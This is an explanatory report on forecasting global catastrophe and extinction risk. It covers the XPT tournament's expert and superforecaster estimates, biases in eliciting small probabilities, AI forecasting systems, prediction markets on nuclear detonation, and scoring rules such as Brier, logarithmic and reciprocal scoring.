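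The best comparison of experts with superforecasters is still the Forecasting Research Institute's XPT, which ran from June to October 2022.

### How the tournament worked

Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, interviewed the economist Ezra Karger, who planned the tournament with Tetlock. He said that the estimates available before it were mostly one writer's opinion, or numbers that people had quickly written down at a conference. The organisers spent about six months on definitions, because earlier writers had used "AI risk" for anything from annoyance to extinction. They then recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, who worked through four stages:

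1. Each person forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's answers.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, experts joined teams of experts, and everyone could revise.
3. The organisers merged the teams so that experts and superforecasters argued with each other, and everyone could revise again.
4. Each team read the other teams' forecasts and had a last chance to change its own.

Everyone estimated the chance of catastrophe (at least a tenth of humanity dying within five years) and of extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) by 2030, 2050 and 2100. They also answered a random selection of 45 shorter-range questions. They explained their reasoning at every stage, writing more than five million words in total. Teammates voted for the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash. For the long-range questions, the organisers also rewarded people for predicting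 other participants' forecasts. The organisers left pathogens out of the main tournament and asked about them in separate surveys, because their funders feared that discussion would spread dangerous information.

The table gives the median estimates for 2100. In the AI and nuclear war rows, the experts are specialists in that hazard. Most of the figures appear in Rose Hadshar's account of the AI results, written with the institute, and tastylive's *Fight Club* gives the experts' 8% estimate for nuclear catastrophe.

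| Cause | Catastrophe, experts | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Extinction, experts | Extinction, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 20% | 9% | 6% | 1% |
| AI | 12% | 2.1% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear war | 8% | 4% | 0.55% | 0.074% |

The superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe from pathogens at 1.8%, with natural pathogens accounting for slightly more of that than engineered ones. They put the chance of one from asteroids, solar flares and other causes outside human control at 0.05%.

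They gave a 0.85% chance of catastrophe from any cause by 2030, 3.85% by 2050 and 9.05% by 2100. A yearly measure would need annual figures, and these forecasts imply about 0.1% a year until 2030, 0.15% a year from then to 2050 and 0.11% a year from then to 2100. Nuclear war accounted for 0.5 percentage points of the risk to 2030 and AI for 0.01. But participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so a publisher would need to ask again before using the AI figures today.

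### Few minds changed

The organisers hoped that argument would bring the two groups closer to agreement. On extinction from AI by 2100, the AI experts' median fell from 6% to 3% and the superforecasters' from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' median was still eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Karger put little weight on even this change. The usual significance test assumes that forecasts are independent, which these weren't, and the news may have changed people's forecasts more than their opponents did.

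Some of the debates were poor. Karger described one in which an expert cited Toby Ord's estimates, a superforecaster replied that these were one philosopher's opinion, and neither made any progress. Participants who commented on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* blamed the format. One said that replies often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten the subject, and that his team was a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another had wanted to set up calls because he couldn't remember ever changing his mind in a comment thread.

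Better conversations probably wouldn't have closed the gap. Karger says the worried and sceptical participants in the later study by Rosenberg and colleagues each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on AI risk and largely understood each other's arguments. The two groups began about 25 percentage points apart. The researchers looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers might bring the groups together, but the answer to the best one would be expected to narrow the gap by only about one point.

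### Who signs up

People who think a danger is large are more likely to make a career of studying it, so a panel of specialists may be worried before it sees any evidence. About 42% of the XPT's experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which concern about existential risk is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In an extreme case, 59 people surveyed before the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leaders in work on these risks, gave a median estimate of 25% for the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100.

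The dropout rate was 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. One reader of the results suggested that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. He proposed giving everyone a personality test and recruiting a third group of academics from unrelated fields, whose time would be as valuable as the experts'.

Selection may also have worked in the other direction. Three superforecasters told Karger that they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks. The most worried experts may have been too busy with work on preventing disasters to spend 50 hours on forecasts. If so, the tournament's superforecasters were more worried than superforecasters in general, and its experts were less worried than their colleagues. Karger isn't very concerned about selection among the experts, since their forecasts resemble those in earlier surveys, but those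 surveys may have drawn on similar people.

### What the superforecasters may have missed

The superforecasters expected rapid progress in AI, which is some evidence against another explanation, that they didn't know enough about it. Their median date for an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of abilities, was 2060, and the experts' was 2046. They expected AI to have written three New York Times bestsellers by 2050, and the experts expected this by 2038. The two groups differed far more on how such systems would affect the world. The AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, and the superforecasters gave 2 to 3%.

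So the superforecasters had mostly accepted that AI would become capable, but not that it would transform the economy or kill everyone. However, in a survey after the tournament, their median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070. If they now share the Metaculus forecast that it will arrive around 2033, their earlier answers suggest that their estimate should be several times higher than it was, though still below the experts'.

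The experts' median for extinction from causes outside human control was 0.004%, almost the same as the superforecasters' 0.0043%, so the experts don't seem to exaggerate all small risks. Scientists have good data on asteroid strikes, which gave both groups a base rate to start from. Without a base rate, people may rely on how fragile they think the world is. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pathogens and nuclear weapons, which a difference in knowledge of AI wouldn't explain.

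Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, favour a psychological explanation. They think participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and felt freer to do so on distant questions because they wouldn't be proved wrong soon enough to be embarrassed. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried others were.

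That pattern fits motivated reasoning, but it also fits a sincere belief that the danger will grow slowly and then quickly. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the start of an exponential curve is hard to tell from a flat line. Two people who disagree about 2070 may therefore both be sincere when they agree about 2025. Outcomes have not settled the matter so far, since the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

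Karger warns against assuming that the truth lies between the two groups, because both could be too high or too low. He advises trying both figures to see whether the decision changes. When the researcher Matt Clancy was studying whether the benefits of faster science outweigh the dangers, which group he believed made a large difference. The choice of group matters less for some other decisions. When the organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or 100 new researchers, among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. A publisher should therefore recruit both groups and print their answers separately, even if it also prints a combined figure.

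### Panels since 2022

In a later study with the Open Nuclear Network, a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear risk, the institute asked experts and superforecasters for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median answer was 5% among experts and 1% among superforecasters. But a different set of superforecasters in the XPT had given a 1.83% chance that nuclear weapons would kill a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, by 2050. Adjusted for the longer period, that is about 1.4%. The XPT group therefore gave a higher probability than the later superforecasters did, for an event with 80 times as many deaths. The people and the years were different, but many forecasters seem to respond to the phrase "nuclear catastrophe" and pay little attention to the number of deaths.

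The institute's main project on AI is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year survey that began in 2025. It questions AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in repeated waves. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, notes that one-off surveys suffer from framing effects, selection and anchoring. Because LEAP asks the same people again, a shift in its median reflects changed opinions rather than a different set of respondents.

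In 2026 the institute asked LEAP how likely it is that a catastrophe will kill more than 10% of the world's population, both from any source and directly because of AI (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*). A replacement for the Clock would need almost the same question. For many of the questions in that wave, panellists gave separate answers for different speeds of AI progress. This improves on the XPT because it can show whether two people disagree about how fast AI will advance or about how dangerous fast progress would be. By June 2026 the panel had reached its eighth wave, in which members updated their summer 2025 forecasts of AI's effect on society by 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

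The panel has had trouble with the wording of its questions. The institute revised its launch report and the post *Introducing LEAP* after critics pointed out that one question had asked panellists to predict other people's answers. A panellist who predicts that 30% of experts will pick the fastest scenario may not give that scenario a 30% chance herself, and might even think it almost certain.

Another recent survey shows why the question has to specify the size of the event. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* questioned 272 experts with the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. The experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. Even one 10% risk over five years is far above the XPT's figures for the death of a tenth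 of humanity. The list includes fraud, discrimination and loss of privacy, so "catastrophic" probably covers much smaller harms, and these numbers don't belong in a measure of global catastrophe.

### Below one per cent

People make two opposite mistakes with very small probabilities. Morris (2023) writes in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* that they usually treat an unlikely event as if it couldn't happen, but give it far too much weight once asked to think about it. The first mistake shows up in insurance. *Valuing insurance against small probability risks* (2024) notes that people buy much less cover against rare disasters than against frequent small losses, and that some research finds they often confuse a low probability with zero. A forecasting survey is likely to produce the second mistake because it makes people think about the event.

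Everyday life teaches people what a 30% chance of rain feels like but gives them little practice telling one in 10,000 from one in a million. Many people therefore use a small percentage to mean "very unlikely" rather than as a quantity. Karger gave the example of Lina Khan, then head of the American competition regulator, who told a New York Times podcast that she was optimistic about the risk of AI causing human extinction. When asked whether she meant the chance was zero, she said no, it was maybe 15%.

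Surveys of the public are similarly inconsistent. Rethink Priorities (2024) asked Americans for the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and reports that the most common answer was about 1% but the median was about 15%. In *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, a survey of 395 Americans, the median chance of extinction from any cause was 1% within 50 years, 5% within 100 and 20% within 500. The first survey's median for AI alone was thus three times the second survey's median for all causes within 100 years, even though the second covered a longer period.

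Some advocates of precaution argue that if forecasters can't tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, governments should treat the smaller figure as the larger and restrict any technology that might carry such a risk. Morris would rather find out whether skilled forecasters can tell the two apart.

### From one in 20 to one in 15 million

The institute discovered how unstable these answers are when it surveyed 912 college graduates, recruited online, alongside the XPT. Asked for percentages, they gave a median chance of 5% for extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures fall between those of the superforecasters and the experts, which made Karger wonder whether the tournament had taught him anything he couldn't have learned from random people on the internet.

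In a follow-up survey of the same sample, the researchers first showed people ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). Participants then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". This time the median was 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, which were lower than before by factors of 750,000 and 600,000 respectively.

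The follow-up changed both the examples and the form of the answer, so it can't show which change caused the fall. The examples did affect some people's answers. When the researchers ran another survey without the least likely examples, several participants chose the lowest probability still on the list. They may have meant that extinction was as unlikely as anything the researchers could name.

The lower figures, which were given as odds, were almost certainly too low, even though the percentages were probably too high. The XPT's superforecasters and experts agreed on about 0.004%, or roughly 1 in 23,000, for extinction from causes outside human control. One in 15 million is about 650 times less than that, and it is supposed to include those causes as well as war, disease and AI.

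AI's share of the extinction risk was similar in both formats. It was 40% in the first set of medians and 50% in the second, although the risks themselves had shrunk almost a millionfold. People may be better at comparing dangers than at estimating the probability of each. If that holds in other samples, a publisher should trust a panel's ranking of hazards more than its estimate of the total risk.

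Nobody has published the same test on experts or superforecasters, which is the most important gap in this evidence. A member of the institute's staff told a reader of the XPT results that he or she expected a smaller effect, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. The reader answered that a much smaller effect could still be huge. If the change of format cut the superforecasters' figure by a factor of a thousand, their 1% would become one in 100,000. The experts were also given anchors, because the XPT's briefing on AI risk listed seven earlier forecasts and surveys, four of which had a figure of exactly 5%.

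### Parts larger than the whole

Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance of a global catastrophe this century. When asked about each cause separately, she gives 4% for nuclear war, 4% for an engineered pandemic, 5% for AI and 4% for everything else, which adds up to 17%. Psychologists call this unpacking. Naming a cause brings to mind ways it could happen that she overlooked when answering the general question. Reluctance to use tiny numbers inflates the total further. If she never goes below 1%, her estimates for ten hazards will add up to at least 10%, even if she thinks all of them are negligible.

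A detailed story can also seem more likely than a vague one. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers led by Katja Grace, the median chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment was 5%. The median was 10% when the question specified that this would happen because people couldn't control AI. The narrower outcome is one way for the broader one to happen, so it can't be more probable. Fewer people answered the narrower question, which may explain some of the difference, but the extra detail probably made the danger easier to imagine.

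By contrast, the XPT's superforecasters gave medians for extinction from AI, nuclear war, pathogens and causes outside human control that add up to 0.47%, less than half of the 1% they gave for extinction from any cause. They may have been thinking of dangers that weren't on the list. The medians for separate hazards also don't have to add up to the median total. If three forecasters each give 10% to a different hazard and zero to the other two, the median for every hazard is zero, while the median total is 10%. A publisher therefore has to check each person's answers, because the group's medians can look inconsistent when every forecaster is consistent, and can look consistent when individual forecasters are not.

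### A better way to ask

Before estimating the chance that a global catastrophe will begin in 2027, a forecaster could practise on rare events with known frequencies, such as deaths from lightning or falling refrigerators, and compare her guesses with the records. Karger suggests trying ten such events. If her guesses are usually ten times too high, her catastrophe estimate may be too high as well, though nobody knows how well skill at guessing accident statistics carries over to forecasting nuclear war.

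The forecaster would then see some reference events. During the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez guessed less than one in a million. When he told her that the chance for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000. The hint worked because she knew something about how stings compare with lightning. For a global catastrophe, the list should run from common events to extremely rare ones, so that unworried forecasters don't simply choose the lowest entry. The events should also resemble the catastrophe being forecast. The chance that lightning kills one person over a lifetime is a poor guide to the chance that something kills 830 million people in a year.

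In a comment on the plans Morris described, Stan Pinsent proposed that forecasters choose the order of magnitude first. They would decide whether the chance lies between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, or lower still, and only then pick a number. The idea is sensible because it makes forecasters think about the part of the answer that matters most, but it remains a proposal.

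Forecasters could give their final answers in the form "50 in 100,000", always with the same denominator. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) suggests that frequencies may be more useful than percentages below 1%, where percentages need decimals. It also warns against comparing "1 in X" figures with different denominators, because some readers take 1 in 700 to be a greater risk than 1 in 500. The paper's evidence is about readers, and forecasters might behave differently.

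When the question is about a quantity, such as a death toll, the organiser can fix a probability and ask forecasters for the toll, for example the number of deaths that a disaster in 2027 has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding. The usual method is to divide the possible tolls into ranges and ask for the probability of each. People who are unsure tend to spread their probability evenly across the ranges, so the choice of ranges affects the result. A forecaster with no idea might give the deadliest range 20% if there are five ranges, but only 10% if there are ten. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) compares the two methods, though for continuous quantities in general and not for catastrophes.

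Once the forecaster has answered several questions, software can show her what her answers imply. Pinsent gave the example of someone who puts extinction from all pathogens at 1% and from natural ones at 0.8%. The program would show her that she is attributing 80% of the risk to natural diseases and prompt her to confirm that she means it. In the same discussion, Vasco Grilo suggested adding questions about intermediate losses. The XPT included questions about a loss of 10% of the population and about a fall below 5,000 people, a loss of 99.99994%. Grilo suspected that many forecasters answering the second question were really picturing a loss of 99% to 99.99%, which would leave 80 million to 800,000 people alive. He thought the intermediate questions would make them notice the difference, and he expected their estimates of extinction to fall.

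A coherence check can catch contradictions but not errors. A forecaster who multiplies all her probabilities by ten will usually pass.

The most dramatic test of reference events and odds combined the two and asked the public questions with no known answer. It showed that together they change forecasts, but not that they improve them. Pavel Atanasov, who wrote the 2022 plan with Karger and Tetlock, has led an experiment that can measure improvement, because researchers can check the answers to its low-probability questions. In 2024, after a few hundred people had given forecasts, some ways of asking were producing more accurate answers than others, but Karger said he didn't yet know whether the result would hold up. The institute also planned to test skilled forecasters in simulated worlds, where researchers know the true probabilities.

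Until such results are available, a publisher could split its panel at random and ask each half the same question in a different format. If one half answers 0.1% and the other 0.0001%, readers should know that before they treat a change from 0.1% to 0.12% as meaningful.

### AI systems that update every day

Unlike a human panel, an AI system can reconsider a dozen hazards every morning, but its forecasts may not be good enough. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reviews 11 analyses in which Metaculus compared AI forecasting programs with its best human forecasters on the same questions. The humans won by a large margin in all four quarterly tournaments, and in May 2026 they were still ahead of every individual program. But the programs had improved steadily, and newer models may since have closed some of the gap.

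In February 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published a LEAP survey that asked superforecasters when AI would beat them on ForecastBench, the institute's benchmark for comparing human and machine forecasts. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects that the institute's summary made them sound more bullish about AI than they were. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' services, but its recommendation to combine them with AI seems reasonable for now.

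All of this evidence comes from questions that resolve fairly soon, and few of them can concern events with a probability of one in a thousand or less. An AI system that forecasts elections and interest rates well might still be wrong by a factor of a hundred about the probability of nuclear war. Its estimate may also not be independent of human forecasts, because the text used to train language models includes many published estimates of catastrophic risk. A model that gives a 1% chance of extinction may be repeating the superforecasters' estimate, in which case including both would count the same estimate twice.

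Models are also easy to test for consistency. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers take questions from ForecastBench and add logically related versions, such as the opposite outcome or a different threshold. They ask a model for a single probability each time, either in a fresh conversation or with its earlier answers still in view. A publisher could do the same with death tolls of at least 5%, 10% and 20% of humanity, and check that the model's probability never rises as the toll increases. It could put thousands of such questions to a model, far more than a human expert would tolerate.

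Daily updates create another problem because a model can give different answers to the same question. Suppose its estimates of the annual risk average 0.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points between runs. The average of 25 runs then has a standard error of 0.04 points, and the difference between two days' averages has a standard error of nearly 0.06 points. An overnight rise from 0.50% to 0.55% could easily be noise, yet it would make headlines. With 2,500 runs a day, the standard error of the difference falls below 0.006 points, so the same rise would be a real change in the model's answer. But the cause might still be a different selection of news articles or an upgrade to the model, rather than a change in the danger.

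AI systems could more safely take over forecasting the early branches of a conditional tree, such as whether a treaty will lapse or two armies will clash within the month. Those questions resolve often enough to show whether a forecaster is accurate. The human panel would decide in advance how much each outcome should change the probability of catastrophe. The published figure could then change every day without AI systems having to estimate the probability of something that has never happened.

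## Reward honest forecasts of events that may leave no one to score them

Forecasting tournaments encourage careful answers by scoring them and rewarding the best. This works for elections and oil prices because forecasters learn the outcome while they still care about their scores. It fails for human extinction because a forecaster who says 0% gets a perfect score in every future that has anyone left to score her, while one who honestly says 3% gets a slightly worse score. Other long-run questions have a milder version of the problem, since a score due in 2100 is unlikely to motivate many people in 2027.

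A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster expects to do best under it by reporting her true belief. But that assumes she will get her score whatever happens. Suppose she believes the probability of a catastrophe is p, and that if it happens, there is only a chance s that anyone will score her forecast. Her best report is then

q = sp / (sp + 1 − p)

If p is 1% and s is 50%, she should report about 0.5%. For extinction, s is zero, so she should report zero whatever she believes. A catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity would leave most forecasters and perhaps the publisher alive, which is another advantage of defining catastrophe that way. But a forecaster who expects chaos afterwards still has a reason to report a lower probability than she believes.

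Open platforms such as Metaculus are exposed to this incentive because members compete for scores. Some have joked about forecasting low on extinction, since nobody will be around to mark them down, and a few may actually do it. This can only lower the site's 1% median, but nobody knows how much effect it has. Many people forecast because they enjoy being right, and may answer honestly without any reward.

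### What prediction markets can price

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum, usually $1, if an event happens. A contract that costs 20 cents implies a probability of about 20%. Traders risk their own money, but they can't enjoy the winnings from a bet on human extinction. The formula above also gives the most a trader should pay for a contract if s is the value to her of a dollar after the catastrophe, relative to a dollar now. If she thinks nuclear war has a 5% chance and would halve the value of money, she should pay at most 2.6 cents for a $1 contract on it, and nothing for a contract on extinction.

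Markets also price small probabilities poorly. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if a catastrophe happens within a year costs 1 cent, and the true probability is 0.1%. A trader who knows this can bet against the catastrophe for 99 cents and expect to gain 0.9 cents, a return of 0.9%. She could probably earn more from a savings account, so she has little reason to correct the price. The problem is worse over long periods. If a catastrophe by 2100 has a 10% chance, a contract that pays $1 in 2100 if none has happened is worth only about 5 cents today to someone who can earn 4% a year elsewhere. An exchange could pay interest on the stakes, but traders would have to trust it to survive until 2100.

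Markets have nevertheless offered bets on nuclear weapons. In March 2026 Polymarket, a large prediction market, listed a contract on whether a nuclear weapon would be detonated by 31 March, by 30 June or before 2027. The Block's *Polymarket removes nuclear detonation market after backlash* (2026) reports that Polymarket advertised a 22% chance for the year on social media, then deleted the post and removed the contract after an outcry. The contract had attracted at least $650,000 in trades. 404 Media's *Polymarket Pulls Bet on Nuclear Detonation in 2026* reports a total of close to a million dollars within a few hours. AlienWP's *Polymarket pulls nuclear war betting markets after backlash* says that earlier contracts implied chances of up to 19% in 2023 and about 12% in 2025, and that all of them resolved to "no".

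Those outcomes are weak evidence that the prices were too high. If the chances had been 19% and 12%, both years would have passed without a detonation 71% of the time. The 22% is harder to trust as an estimate. Anyone confident that there would be no detonation could have bet 78 cents to get back a dollar by the end of the year, a gain of 28%. Either traders were seriously worried or too few people had bet for the price to mean much. There was also no target or death toll in the contract's title, so even an accurate price would have been little help in estimating the chance of a global catastrophe.

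Critics feared that officials with secret knowledge would profit. The Block reports that several new accounts made about $1 million by betting on American strikes against Iran shortly before the attacks. Such trades can make a price more accurate and therefore more useful as a warning. They can also reveal military plans to the enemy, and they reward people who may be able to cause the event they bet on. Polymarket removed another war-related market in April and apologised for it (Rogelberg, 2026, *Polymarket apologizes after letting users bet on downed U.S. pilots in Iran*).

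Kalshi, a rival exchange, ran a market on whether Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, would lose power. When he died, Kalshi used a "death carveout" to settle the contracts at the last traded price. The clause keeps people from profiting directly from a death, but a similar clause in a contract on mass deaths would remove much of the reward for foreseeing them.

American regulators have made most such contracts impractical. By statute, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees these exchanges, can find contracts on war, terrorism or assassination contrary to the public interest, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CFTC Issues Prediction Market Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on Public Interest Determinations* (2026) reports that the agency had previously relied on a broad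 prohibition. In June, the CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026) proposed a new procedure, including a test of when a contract "involves" one of these activities.

The CFTC approved the final rule in early December. According to EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026), the rule creates a 90-day review instead of an automatic ban. But the CFTC expects to find contracts that settle directly on war contrary to the public interest in the overwhelming majority of cases.

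Prediction markets could still cover some of the early events on a conditional tree. Contracts on whether the United States and Russia will sign a new warhead treaty, how an AI system will score on a test, or how far a new virus will spread don't seem to pay out based on war. These questions resolve soon, and traders can spend their winnings. But the CFTC expects to block the kind of contract that would cover a clash between two nuclear powers, even though such a clash would give forecasters more information than most other events.

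A publisher can still ask about war in a prediction poll, in which people state probabilities and receive scores. Karger and colleagues preferred polls to markets in their 2022 plan for better tournaments. They acknowledged that a market's changing price gives traders constant feedback, but cited research in which polls did better on questions lasting months or years. Polls also give the organiser a wider choice of scoring rules and make it easier to identify skilled forecasters.

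### The Brier and logarithmic rules

The 2022 plan compares two proper scoring rules. Let f be the probability that a forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. For a yes-or-no question,

Brier score = 2 × (1 − f)²

Logarithmic score = ln(f)

The Brier score is a penalty that ranges from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible. The logarithmic score is 0 for a perfect forecast and falls without limit as f approaches zero. The table shows how three forecasts score if the event happens. It also shows each forecaster's expected loss from not reporting 1% when the true probability is 1%.

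| | Report 0.1% | Report 1% | Report 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier penalty if the event happens | 1.996 | 1.960 | 1.620 |
| Logarithmic score if it happens | −6.9 | −4.6 | −2.3 |
| Expected Brier loss if the truth is 1% | 0.00016 | 0 | 0.016 |
| Expected logarithmic loss if the truth is 1% | 0.014 | 0 | 0.071 |

When the event happens, the Brier rule gives nearly the same score to a forecaster who said 0.1% and one who said 1%, a tenfold difference in estimated risk. The logarithmic rule gives them clearly different scores. It also gives a score of minus infinity to anyone who called the event impossible, while a forecaster can recover from a bad Brier score. Karger and colleagues recommend logarithmic scoring for existential risks for these reasons.

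Neither the Brier rule nor the logarithmic rule gives a forecaster much reason to work out whether the probability of a catastrophe is 0.1% or 1%. Under the Brier rule, reporting 0.1% when the truth is 1% adds less than a hundredth as much to her expected penalty as reporting 40% when the truth is 50%. Under the logarithmic rule, the first error adds about 70% as much as the second. But if a publisher pays $1,000 for each point of logarithmic score, getting the small probability right is worth only $14 to her on average, which won't pay for many hours of research. If both small probabilities are ten times smaller, it is worth $1.40. A larger payment per point would help only if she expected to pay the penalty after a catastrophe.

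### Predicting the other team

Reciprocal scoring avoids the wait by grading forecasters against each other's answers. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) describe and test it in *Reciprocal Scoring*. A tournament would work roughly like this:

1. The organiser recruits forecasters with strong records and assigns them at random to two teams that can't communicate.
2. Members of each team research the question and share their evidence.
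3. Each forecaster predicts the other team's median forecast.
4. The organiser pays her more the closer she comes, using the squared distance between her prediction and that median.
5. Everyone sees the results within days, even if the question is about 2100.

A forecaster doesn't know what the other team will say, but she knows its members are skilled and studying the same question. Her best guess at their answer should therefore be close to her best guess at the truth. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the accurate answer as a Schelling point, a choice people can converge on without communicating because each expects the others to choose it.

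Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing with each other can settle on an inaccurate answer. In an example from the 2021 paper, Anna, Bob and Charlie must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and each wins a prize only if all three agree. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Once they settle on any of these answers, none of them gains by changing theirs alone.

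Two further assumptions rule out the lazy answers. Bob and Charlie must know that at least one person, Anna, will always do the work, and everyone must expect people who do the work to reach the same figure. Bob and Charlie can then win only by doing the work too.

The paper also gives a more general model. Each forecaster receives a clue about the true value θ, and more effort, e, makes the clue more precise. She chooses a forecast f to maximise

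−α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e)

Here α is how much she cares about the truth, π is the size of the prize for matching the others, f̄ is their average forecast and C(e) is the cost of her effort. Since everyone's clue is equally likely to be too high or too low, her own clue is her best estimate of both θ and f̄, so she reports it honestly. A larger prize also makes her work harder.

This result depends on forecasters starting with no shared information about the answer. Suppose instead that everyone has seen a published estimate of 5%, while their private evidence, which is equally reliable, points to 1%. Forecasters who care only about the truth give the two equal weight and report 3%. If they care equally about the truth and the prize, they give their own evidence only a third of the weight and report about 3.7%. If they care only about the prize, they all report 5%, because it is the one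 figure everyone knows the others have seen. Estimates of existential risk are especially prone to this problem because the same few published figures are so widely repeated.

Small probabilities are a problem for squared distance too. Forecasting 0.1% when the other team's median is 1% is a tenfold miss, but the difference is only 0.9 percentage points, so the penalty is less than a hundredth of that for forecasting 40% when the median is 50%. A publisher could instead measure the distance between the logarithms of the forecasts, which would penalize a tenfold miss equally at any level.

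### The 2021 experiments

Karger, Monrad and colleagues first tested the method on questions with known answers. In early June 2021 they asked people recruited online to forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including COVID-19 cases in India, the price of oil and the temperature in Sydney. After they had removed people who rushed or failed basic checks, 1,284 remained. These had been assigned at random to three groups:

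- The Brier group competed for accuracy, with $100 for each of the five best forecasters.
- The reciprocal group competed for the same prizes by trying to match a panel of superforecasters.
- The control group entered a lottery for the prizes, whatever they forecast.

The main measure was the error in each person's middle estimate, on a scale where lower is better. The median score was −0.53 in the Brier group, −0.52 in the reciprocal group and −0.34 in the control group. Chance could easily explain the gap between the first two, but not the advantage of either over the control group. On a broader measure that used each person's whole range of estimates, the Brier group did somewhat better than the reciprocal group (−0.61 versus −0.51), a gap that chance would produce only about 3% of the time. The 17 superforecasters scored −0.87 on the main measure, much better than any of the three groups.

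People who tried to predict good forecasters' answers did nearly as well as people who tried to predict the outcomes. But those forecasters were good at these questions, and nobody can establish that anyone is good at forecasting extinction. The questions were also about ordinary quantities less than four weeks away, not rare events. Awarding prizes to only the top five is another weakness, because it can make an extreme guess more attractive than an honest one, even under a proper scoring rule.

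The second study used the method on questions that nobody could settle. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19, and how each of 13 policies or combinations of policies would change the toll. Each forecaster's pay depended on how close their forecasts came to the other team's median. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83, where 1 means identical rankings. They expected a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to save the most lives, over 40,000 in 2020.

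Despite their agreement, they underestimated the death toll. The forecasters' median was 280,000 deaths in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021. Just under 379,000 people died in 2020, and another 317,000 or so had died by late September 2021. Later research supported some of the rankings, such as the low value of banning only gatherings of more than 50 people, but found weaker evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the teams had ranked as the best single policy. There was also no comparison group, so teams with a different incentive might have agreed just as closely.

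Of the nineteen participants who completed an anonymous survey afterwards, twelve said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they sometimes hadn't, and estimated the average difference at about 15%. That is small compared with the tenfold disagreements common in forecasts of extinction, though people may not notice how much a prize has shifted their answers.

### When both teams are wrong

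The most serious objection to reciprocal scoring is that it rewards forecasters for predicting opinions rather than events. If both teams share a false belief, a forecaster who recognises the error will lose money by saying so. Karger and colleagues concede in the 2022 plan that agreement may reflect "shared misconceptions". They call reciprocal scores a "silver standard" and want organisers to check them against questions whose outcomes can be observed.

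They call one such check "shadowing". Each time forecasters answer a question about the world, they also predict the other team's answer. When short-range questions resolve, the organiser can see how well success at one task predicts success at the other, and how quickly that relationship weakens as the forecasting range increases.

Karger and colleagues expect fast feedback to slow the loss of accuracy as the forecast period lengthens. In their example, forecasts 25 years ahead keep 24% of their initial accuracy under ordinary scoring and 59% under reciprocal scoring. They chose these rates for illustration, and the 2021 experiments can't support them because their forecasts covered only a few weeks to 17 months.

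A forecaster might also copy the bias she expects in the other team. If she thinks the others are obsessed with biological war, she can raise her forecast without doing any research. Karger and colleagues would discourage this by recruiting superforecasters, whom each team should expect to be accurate. That is a good solution for a question like next year's oil price, but on extinction, forecasters may know that superforecasters tend to give low figures and predict a low figure themselves. In the XPT, which used reciprocal scoring for its long-range questions, superforecasters and experts still finished far apart, so the method doesn't force different groups to agree.

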